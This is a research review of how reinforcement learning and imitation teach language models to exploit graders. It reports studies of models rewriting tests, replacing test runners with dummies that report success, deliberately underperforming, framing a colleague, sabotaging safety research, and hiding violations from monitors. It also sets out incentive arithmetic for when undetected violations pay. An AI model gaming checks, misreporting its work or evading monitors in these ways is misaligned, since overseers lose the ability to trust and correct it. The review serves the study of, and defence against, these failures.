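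A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so awareness of a grader is not the same as reward-seeking. A model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that the grader rewards obedience. By the end of o3's capabilities training, its reasoning about tests had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

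This makes written reasoning hard to use as a measure of reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints each wrote about satisfying a grader in roughly 30% of transcripts. Either there was a real change that the reasoning didn't show, or the grader gap overstates the change. The late checkpoint did search for grading scripts and similar files more often than the early one on these tests.

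### Why RL might favour reward-seeking

A toy model helps to explain when RL would produce a reward-seeker. Suppose that each answer comes either from reasoning about the grader or from habits specific to the task. If p is the share that comes from reasoning about the grader, the expected reward in one environment is

R = p·s + (1 − p)·h

where s is the average reward for answers that reason about the grader and h is the average for the others. The derivative of R with respect to the log-odds of p is p(1 − p)(s − h). RL therefore strengthens reward-seeking when it scores better, but very slowly if p is small. Meanwhile RL also improves the habits, and once h catches up with s, the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears.

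For example, if p is 0.1%, s is 0.6 and h is 0.4, the push towards reward-seeking is about 0.0002. The push to improve the habits is (1 − p)·h(1 − h), or about 0.24, which is 1,200 times as strong. Training in a single environment would therefore probably improve the habits rather than increase reward-seeking.

Training on many environments can reverse this. Suppose reasoning about graders carries over perfectly from each environment to all the others, while the habits do not carry over at all. The pushes towards reward-seeking then add up, and with 1,200 environments their total would initially equal the push on each habit. The rarer such reasoning is before RL, the more environments are needed to match that push.

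The conclusion depends heavily on what carries over from one environment to another. Arithmetic is also useful in many environments, and it requires no thought about a grader. The toy model also treats the two kinds of answer as separate, although a reward-seeker usually needs the same skills as anyone else to do the task. To test the conclusion properly, researchers would have to measure these quantities while training a real language model.

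### Approval as a goal or as a means

The grader gap is evidence against the view that RL gives models only task-specific habits, since such habits would not change in response to new beliefs about what a grader likes. It does not refute Turner's prediction about reward optimizers, which are models that try to influence the reward signal itself.

The gap also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or, like a schemer, as a means to another goal, because either kind of model would follow the grader's preference about list comprehensions. Redwood Research argues that other motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

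To seek approval as a means to an end, a model has to consider what happens after grading. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reports some thinking of this kind in a Chinese model. But considering the future effects of training is not the same as behaving well in order to control them.

Document fine-tuning might help separate the two motives. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that a bad grade leads to retraining, and another to believe that grades have no lasting consequences. A model that values approval for its own sake should try to please the grader in both cases, while one that is protecting another goal should care much less about the grade in the second. But such beliefs may be hard to implant cleanly. When researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its abilities if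 it scored too well on a benchmark, it sometimes concluded that they had already done so, and deliberately did badly to match.

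## Do exploits learned by reward differ from exploits learned by imitation?

The grader-gap experiments suggest that RL can teach a model something broader than a few exploits. Models can also learn exploits through SFT, by copying answers that contain them. SFT teaches the version in the examples, while RL reinforces whichever version the model samples and the grader accepts. This difference could affect both the form an exploit takes and what else the model learns with it.

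### One task, two exploits

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in *Countdown-Code* that a model can cheat on. The model has to combine some numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. One file holds the numbers and the target, and another holds the test. The model can edit both, so it can change the target to a number it knows how to reach, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. A separate check compares each answer with the original problem, but training never uses this check.

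Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat through RL alone. It ended up cheating in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat only after the researchers fine-tuned it on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, a few of which cheated. After RL, it cheated in 96% of its answers at a temperature of zero, always by rewriting the test. It probably copied this method from o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated the same way. The two models differ in size as well as training, so training may not explain the whole difference between them. But the result fits with *OPD Before RL*, where RL also amplified a behavior that a model had learned by imitation.

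The cheating also changed form when the models moved to other tasks. On the HumanEval programming problems, the models could not rewrite the tests, but some stored the answers to the visible ones. Of the 7B model's solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% involved cheating before any of this training and 38% did after SFT and RL. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL, so the cheating in that model spread mostly during RL.

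### Which habit lasts longer?

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compares how persistent exploits are after each kind of training. It uses four environments with built-in flaws, which IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes in plain terms:

- Harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and models learned to behave safely only when the style suggested a test.
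- Models reported whether their own answers were correct, and audits were so rare that it paid to claim success every time.
- Models wrote summaries for a metric that counted overlapping words.
- Models submitted code in a data record that also contained their score, which they could edit.

Models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to, and their ordinary performance sometimes improved at the same time. In several cases, exploits learned through RL lasted longer than those learned through SFT on another model's outputs.

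One possible reason is that SFT stops raising an exploit's probability once it matches the examples, while RL can push it close to 100%. Suppose developers repair the grader and continue RL with eight answers per prompt. If the model uses the exploit in 80% of its answers, about 83% of the groups will contain at least one answer without it, which might earn a reward. If the model uses the exploit in 99.9% of its answers, fewer than 1% of the groups will contain such an answer, and the rest would produce no update. To test whether RL also makes exploits harder to remove for other reasons, researchers would have to start both models at the same exploit rate.

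*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits learned through RL in one environment carried over to others in "structured but limited ways". IBM Research describes them as broadly generalisable skills, a stronger claim than the paper makes. EleutherAI's experiments with GPT-OSS showed that exploits learned through SFT can also carry over.

Other kinds of training besides RL can also find shortcuts that nobody demonstrated. Rogero cites image classifiers that learned to diagnose pneumonia from labelled X-rays partly by recognising which hospital each scan came from. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

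### What RL adds to a fine-tuned model

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared image-reading models before and after RL, with RL at each model size starting from the same SFT model. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. After training with this reward, a larger judging model classed 42.6% of the two-billion-parameter model's answers as reward hacking, and 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's.

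Yao and colleagues argue that RL created new failures, because exploits were more common among the answers whose reward RL had raised than among all answers. For example, if 40 of 100 answers were exploits, and RL raised the reward on 50 answers that included 30 of them, the exploit rate would be 40% overall but 60% among the answers that gained reward. This links the exploits to the reward, but the SFT model might have made some of the same mistakes in a form that scored lower. The fall in quality is better evidence that RL created new failures, since the judge rated the answer after RL as worse than the SFT model's in 54.9% of comparisons, even at 32 billion parameters.

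When the reward also compared answers with a reference, the largest model's average quality rose slightly above that of its SFT version, although 26.4% of its answers still got worse. So RL did not always do worse than imitation, and the result depended heavily on the grader. The judge came from the same Qwen family as the models it judged and may share some of their blind spots.

### From cheating to other misconduct

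A more serious worry is that a model that learns to cheat will start to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in the original tests when users in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The model seems to have learned from what the answers implied about who was giving them.

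The closest comparison between SFT and RL is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained o3-mini by RL with a grader that rewarded bad answers in some of the same subjects. In separate experiments, GPT-4o learned to cheat on programming tasks by imitating examples, and o3-mini learned to do so through RL with a weak grader.

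| What the model learned | GPT-4o, through SFT | o3-mini, through RL |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice or insecure code | Broad misalignment | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating on programming tasks | None on the main test, but more deception and sabotage of oversight | None on the main test, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

The behavior the models learned seems to have mattered more than the training method. Cheating did have side effects under both methods. Both models more often claimed to have answers that required tools they lacked, and more often removed safety checks that blocked a goal. But the table compares two different models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, so it cannot rule out a smaller effect of the training method.

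Fine-tuning on human mistakes caused much less misalignment than fine-tuning on synthetic bad advice. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code written by people, its misalignment score stayed below 1% as long as its answers remained coherent. The bad advice consisted of deliberately wrong answers generated by a model, whereas most programmers who leave security holes do so by accident.

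Earlier safety training made little difference to the results of supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning, models that hadn't had safety training became considerably more misaligned than those that had. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it trains on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning.

Dubiński and colleagues found related evidence using only SFT. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When later tests on other questions included the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's. Training on a model's own outputs also reduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

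### Why the RL results disagree

Also in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in RL led to strong emergent misalignment. They told Claude models about exploits, in added training documents or in the prompt, and then trained the models on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Three later projects used open models.

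| Project | Models | How the models learned about exploits | Misconduct beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Documents or the prompt | Strong on all the tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents, the prompt or both | Uneven |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | The prompt, sometimes with documents | A clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 | Their own attempts during RL | Almost none |

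The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction produced the uneven results. In one test, an AI trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules so that the firm would expand the AI's role. One seven-billion-parameter Olmo model did this in 65% of runs, but it undermined a monitoring system in 4% of runs and gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of Betley's questions. A version trained in the same environments without the loopholes also drifted towards misalignment, so learning to cheat may not explain all of the first model's behaviour.

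An experiment with Llama 3.3 70B provides stronger evidence that learning exploits can lead to other misconduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used RL to train the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and gave it hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found the opposite. Their models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, discovered many kinds of exploit without hints. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before trying one, and in some runs it replaced the program that executed the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on MacDiarmid's tests of misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes undermined a monitor, as it had before training. They also cheated less persistently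 in new environments, often trying one exploit and then stopping. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and did not become generally malicious.

The choice of models could explain part of the disagreement. GPT-OSS 120b also showed little increase in misconduct in the Institute's prompted runs. It can still become misaligned, as both it and Kimi did when Yudelson and Ivanov repeated Betley's experiment on them. But that experiment changed both the training method and the material, using insecure code instead of test exploits. Given the OpenAI results, the insecure code alone could account for the difference.

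Telling models about exploits may also make wider misconduct more likely. In all three projects that found such misconduct, the models had read descriptions of the exploits, which may have led them to think of cheating as a single kind of behaviour and connect it with bad character. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment when only the prompt described the exploits, so documents are not essential. Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that called cheating evil, and it did not produce misalignment. However, they added it after the models had learned to cheat, and the models never mentioned it in their reasoning.

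Documents can change what a model learns from RL. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. When documents instead connected cheating with particular ethical stances, the models adopted those stances after learning to cheat, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations more reliably than they can override old ones.

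The variety of exploits is a less convincing explanation. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their three exploits were too easy to memorise and that a wider range would produce more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used a much wider range and found less misalignment, although almost all their environments involved software engineering.

Standard tests can also miss misbehavior that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on plain questions, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A model that learned to cheat through RL might likewise behave badly only in situations that resemble its training. Published results may also be unrepresentative. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several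 earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through RL had failed and had not been published.

### Passing exploits back and forth

Imitation and RL can also strengthen the same exploit one after the other. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers often do when preparing SFT data. Of these, 187 (about 1.2%) had passed by cheating. After SFT, the student models almost never cheated. But during RL, several models that had not learned to cheat through RL alone began cheating within 100 steps, and some ended up cheating in most of their answers. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before SFT and repeated the same RL on the 7B model, cheating stayed close to zero. SFT on the cheating solutions had apparently made the exploit just common enough for RL to reinforce it.

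Models differed in how readily they learned to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B never did, and Llama 3.2 3B cheated in fewer than 20% of its answers. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B model on only 2,000 solutions, of which 100 cheated, it cheated in about 80% of its answers after RL. This training set had fewer cheating solutions than the earlier one, but they made up a larger share of it.

Training on mostly honest examples may protect a model from learning to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat in about 60% of its answers through RL alone, but reached only about 19% after SFT on a set in which 5% of solutions used the exploit. Copying the other 95% may have made the model better at solving the problems honestly, so it had less to gain from the exploit.

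Exploits also spread from teacher to student outside this arithmetic game. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that exploits learned by a capable model spread to other models through SFT on its outputs. If the teacher had learned to cheat through RL, RL and imitation would form a cycle.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless version of this cycle in widely used models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher on this reward than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

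The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. Some of the models' outputs became supervised fine-tuning data for later models. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in this data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar verbal tics. GPT-5.5 used the creature words even more than GPT-5.4, although it launched without the Nerdy personality.

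GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its increased use of creature words could have come from the reward, from earlier models' answers in its training data, or from both. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. Removing the reward alone might not have been enough, because later models could still have learned the habit from those answers.

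## Which safeguards come under pressure, and what reduces it?

OpenAI changed both a reward and a dataset to get rid of the goblins, because either could have kept the habit going. How to protect a safeguard likewise depends on how training puts pressure on it, and especially on whether it is inside the training loop, meaning that its output changes the reward.

### Four safeguards

In RL, the grader's verdict is always the reward. Pretraining doesn't use a grader, so imitation weakens one only by teaching the model exploits that people have written about. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives an example of what RL can add. In one task, an agent had to carry out repairs but was rewarded based on reports about them. After RL, the reported score was close to its maximum, but the agent made less progress on the actual repairs than before.

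A monitor that only alerts staff is outside the training loop, because its alerts do not affect the model's reward. If developers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags an answer, RL strengthens the exploits that the monitor misses. Developers can also unintentionally bring a monitor partly into the loop if they rerun training with different settings until the alarms stop. Imitating human text does not adapt a model to a particular monitor, but it can teach the model what monitors usually look for. Penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide them without stopping the behaviour.

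A model's trained tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, so any further training can change it. Imitation can create this tendency, as when training on 500 examples of safe answers made a model much less harmful. RL can strengthen it by rewarding refusals, but RL on ordinary tasks can make refusals rarer if it gives no reward for declining. The model also has to recognise that something is wrong before it can refuse. Mou, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings to study whether models find loopholes in the rules that govern societies. Models trained to refuse did so when prompts were openly harmful, but rarely when exploits were framed as ordinary reward maximisation.

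Software enforces sandboxes and permissions, so training does not change them directly. But imitation can teach a model how engineers get around them, and RL can reward doing so when it helps to finish a task. In another task from *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, an agent could get more done by using resources it had no permission to use. RL increased the genuine work the agent did, but under restricted permissions it also sharply increased violations. On some tasks, violations appeared only after RL. However, each setting had only 48 attempts, so seeing no violations before RL suggests only that the rate was below about 6%.

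A safeguard that does not exist can still influence an agent that expects it. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) write that many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the answers they needed. A public description of the benchmark had led them to expect a check on how they got those answers, so they kept attacking other systems to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check.

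### When a violation pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, treats this pressure as a question of incentives. An agent earns a reward for accomplishing a mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let v be the reward for accomplishing the mission by breaking the rule, c the reward for complying, P the penalty and d the chance of detection. Breaking the rule has the higher expected reward if v − dP > c, which means

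d < (v − c) / P

Suppose breaking the rule earns a reward of 1, complying earns 0.2, and the penalty for being caught is 4. Breaking the rule then has the higher expected reward if the chance of detection is below 0.8/4, or 20%.

Even if a monitor does much better than that on average, some violations may still increase expected reward because they are harder to catch.

| Behaviour | Chance of detection | Expected reward |
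|---|---|---|
| Complying | None | 0.2 |
| Breaking the rule openly | 50% | −1.0 |
| Breaking the rule and hiding it | 10% | 0.6 |

If nine out of ten violations are open, the monitor catches 46% of all violations. RL would make open violations rarer and hidden ones more common, so the detection rate would fall towards 10%. Baum warns that more training can make a model less safe in this way. Baum also argues that such training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles to get round rather than as evidence of what the developers want. On this account, better monitors help, but they leave developers in a contest with the model where even one loss may be unacceptable.

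The argument assumes that training finds roughly whatever behavior earns the most reward. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes a trained system as searching approximately for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and expects larger models trained for longer to search better. The experiments on exposure support a more limited version, since a model may never learn a hidden violation that appears once in a billion answers, however much reward it would earn. The inequality therefore gives the direction of the pressure but not its speed. It also treats the reward for complying as fixed, although models get better at doing tasks honestly during training. If that reward rose to 0.8, the violation would have the higher expected reward only when the chance of detection was below 5%.

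Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, adds the burden of concealment to a similar model. When a system is fairly sure of solving a task, penalising the cheating that a monitor catches can make honest work the better option again. For other tasks, the penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating if hiding is less of a burden than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating brings more net reward than honest work. When a task is impossible and cheating and hiding are both little burden, only near-certain detection deters hidden cheating.

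A larger penalty lowers the chance of detection needed to remove the incentive. With a penalty of 80 instead of 4, a 1% chance would be enough in the example. Gans and Holden point out that developers can choose the size of the penalty, so rare random audits can work if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance when an audit will come. If the agent can erase the evidence, they recommend making concealment harder or making violations less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping. Hochberg similarly finds that neither rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible nor withdrawing the reward for cheating always favours concealment. If an honest report earned 0.6 instead of 0.2, the hidden violation in the table would no longer earn more than complying.

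*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) makes the broader claim that penalties cannot instil a norm at all. Training penalises only the violations it detects, so a model that always complies and one that complies only when someone would notice both go unpenalised. Developers could set traps in which a violation looks unobserved but is still penalised. According to the paper, this works only if the model cannot tell a trap from real use. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when a prompt mentioned a benchmark, which suggests that some models can make such distinctions.

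A model that complies only when observed can earn the same reward as one that always complies, but training may not be equally likely to produce both. Complying only when observed requires the extra skill of recognising observation, which a model may never need to learn if simple compliance already scores well. Conditional compliance is therefore possible, but equal reward is not enough to conclude that training will usually produce it.

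### Penalising or discarding exploits

Hardening an environment can remove exploits entirely. A rule that blocks one exploit may leave others, and a KL penalty only discourages the model from learning them. If a loophole remains, developers can use a monitor to stop RL from reinforcing the exploit.

*Steering RL Training* compared two ways of using a monitor during training, in the environment where Qwen3-4B learned to replace the function that ran its tests. One gave flagged answers a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution, and the other, screening, discarded them before the update. The researchers ran each version three times. With a perfect monitor, the trained model used the loophole about 0% of the time after penalties and 0.9% after screening, compared with 79% without either. Models trained with either method also solved more problems honestly than a model trained without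 the loophole in its environment.

Screening did slightly worse because it only withholds reinforcement from exploits, while a penalty makes them rarer. The monitor did not flag answers that solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function, so replacing the function kept becoming more common.

Real monitors make mistakes, so exploits can still score above average. Suppose that passing earns 1, the penalty is also 1, and the monitor misjudges a random share e of all answers. An exploit then earns an average of 1 − (1 − e) = e. If the model solves a problem honestly in a share p of its attempts, honest attempts earn an average of p − e, because the monitor wrongly penalises a share e of them. A rare exploit therefore scores above average when p is less than 2e. With a monitor that is 90% accurate, this happens on problems the model solves less than 20% of the time. With one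 that is 70% accurate, the threshold rises to 60%.

In the benchmark, one of the three runs with penalties from a 90% accurate monitor learned the exploit, and exploit use averaged 15% across the three. But a monitor's accuracy did not reliably predict how well it prevented the exploit. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was only 80% accurate during training, yet none of its penalty runs learned the exploit. The researchers suggest that it may have detected early signs of cheating. A language model acting as judge was only about 50% accurate but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the exploits. Penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening learned the exploit.

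False alarms also do harm, because they penalize or discard honest work. Less accurate monitors left the model worse at coding under both methods, and slightly more so with penalties. When screening discards most of a batch, any exploit the monitor misses has a larger influence on the update.

Some evidence suggested that the model also learned to evade its monitors. In runs where the model learned the exploit, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one of these runs, answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. There were too few such runs to establish the cause, but a later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. It also introduced environments where the exploits were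 flattery in medical conversations and invented facts in biographies.

Better detectors can suppress exploits with less loss of skill. *hacktrace* (2026) compared penalties from its own detector with penalties from a simple classifier of the submitted text, using eight runs of each. Between steps 21 and 120, cheating accounted for 2.2% of passing answers with the new detector and 5.6% with the text classifier. Honest passes made up 28.2% of all attempts with the new detector and 23.8% with the text classifier.

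In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor of a coding model's internal activity before RL had made exploits common, without using any examples of the model's own exploits. The same monitor, unchanged, detected exploits later in training. RL guided by the same internal measurements produced fewer exploits and more honest successes than unguided RL. Like penalties and screening, this guidance makes the model sample exploits less often but leaves the loophole open.

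### Delaying the exploit

Developers could avoid some of these problems by choosing a safer training recipe in advance. SimHack, a simulator from Deng and colleagues, sorts possible answers to each prompt into correct solutions, exploits and everything else. It draws a batch of answers from the current probabilities, then updates those probabilities with a rule fitted to real training runs. The rule accounts for how prompts affect one another.

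The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the training step at which exploits would make up half the answers from a four-billion-parameter model. On eight recipes not used to fit it, its predictions of the median step were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of the same recipe. Five runs give only a rough estimate because individual runs vary so much.

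They then used SimHack to select four promising ways of ordering the training problems. In real runs, exploits took over 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Before that point, the model's rate of honest solutions was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. This delay may be enough if developers can finish training before exploits take over. But the grader still accepts the exploit, so it could still take over if training runs longer. The simulator also needs earlier runs in the same environment and a way to detect the exploit in them, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has learned to recognise.

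SimHack can also help with repairs, because it estimates which prompts are most likely to spread exploits to others. Correcting the graders for those prompts would remove the exploits there. Counting exploits could direct developers to the wrong prompts, because the most frequent exploits are not always the most influential.

Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues proposed in 2026 as a defence against reward hacking, penalises large gradients during training. This favours policies whose expected reward changes little when the weights change slightly. The hope is that the reward is more trustworthy in these flat regions than at a sharp peak. The penalty would change what the model learns without needing a monitor to label exploits. But flatness cannot always separate exploits from honest solutions. If a model uses an accepted exploit in every answer, all its answers score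 the same and the policy gradient is zero, just as it would be for a model that always answered correctly. The method may therefore help steer training away from an exploit, but it gives the model no reason to abandon one it already uses in every answer.

### Changing the instructions

Inoculation prompting lets the model exploit the grader during training but tries to limit what it learns from doing so. Developers add a system prompt that encourages the exploit or presents it as acceptable, then remove the prompt after training. The model is meant to learn to cheat when asked, rather than by default. The method deliberately increases how often the model exploits the grader during training, in the hope of reducing this afterwards.

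Inoculation has had mixed results. According to *Steering RL Training*, earlier work found that it reduced reward hacking learned through SFT in Qwen 2 7B. Anthropic found that it could also stop reward hacking learned through RL from spreading into wider misalignment in a larger model. In the benchmark's own RL runs, protection was modest and inconsistent. Some models rarely used the loophole once the prompt was removed, while others had learned it almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole and told the model that its only objective was to pass the tests, but it also reduced coding performance the most.

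These findings are compatible, because the benchmark did not test for wider misalignment and Anthropic's experiments did not test whether the cheating persisted. Inoculation therefore looks more useful for limiting what a model generalises from an exploit than for preventing the exploit. The cheating might also return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training, as happened with the models whose misalignment depended on context.

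Clearer instructions can also reduce cheating after training. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), seven models worked on tasks where a test contradicted the specification. Two Claude models followed the specification without further guidance. The other five cheated in 88% of runs, sometimes calling the tests "the source of truth". When the researchers added one sentence saying whether the test or the specification should take priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict.

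That sentence lowered the rate of cheating without changing what the models had learned. The instructions in that case really did conflict, so the sentence may help less when a model can already identify an exploit as wrong. In Dreadnode's cybersecurity tests, for example, a prompt against cheating made four models cheat more.

### Rewarding good conduct

RL can reinforce honesty as well as exploits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI by replacing 5% of a model's usual RL data with realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. In one, a user wants to change the lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit. The grading criteria favour a small, reversible trial over an update to the whole fleet.

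The researchers compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of RL, but only the usual data. On new conversations of this kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better on 44 of 53 separately designed evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The evaluations that improved included tests of deception and reward hacking.

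The gains extended beyond the subjects in the new data, which is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations, the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including one for reward hacking in code.

The model also resisted prompts designed to make it behave badly, but remained just as responsive to helpful ones. After further training on harmful medical advice, it kept more of its good behaviour outside medicine than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had received no RL, so the difference may come from RL in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

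This remedy seems to change what a model learns and make it use exploits less often, without fixing flaws in the graders. The experiment does not show whether the improvement would last through much longer training with a grader that accepts an easy exploit. The criteria for good conduct are also used for grading, and a model could learn to satisfy them by sounding cautious or honest.

Baum also raises the concern that a model may learn to respect safety rules only in situations that resemble alignment training. The transfer from health conversations to code is evidence against the simplest version of this concern, since the two look very different. It is weaker evidence about how a model behaves in real work, because the model might recognise both as tests of its conduct.
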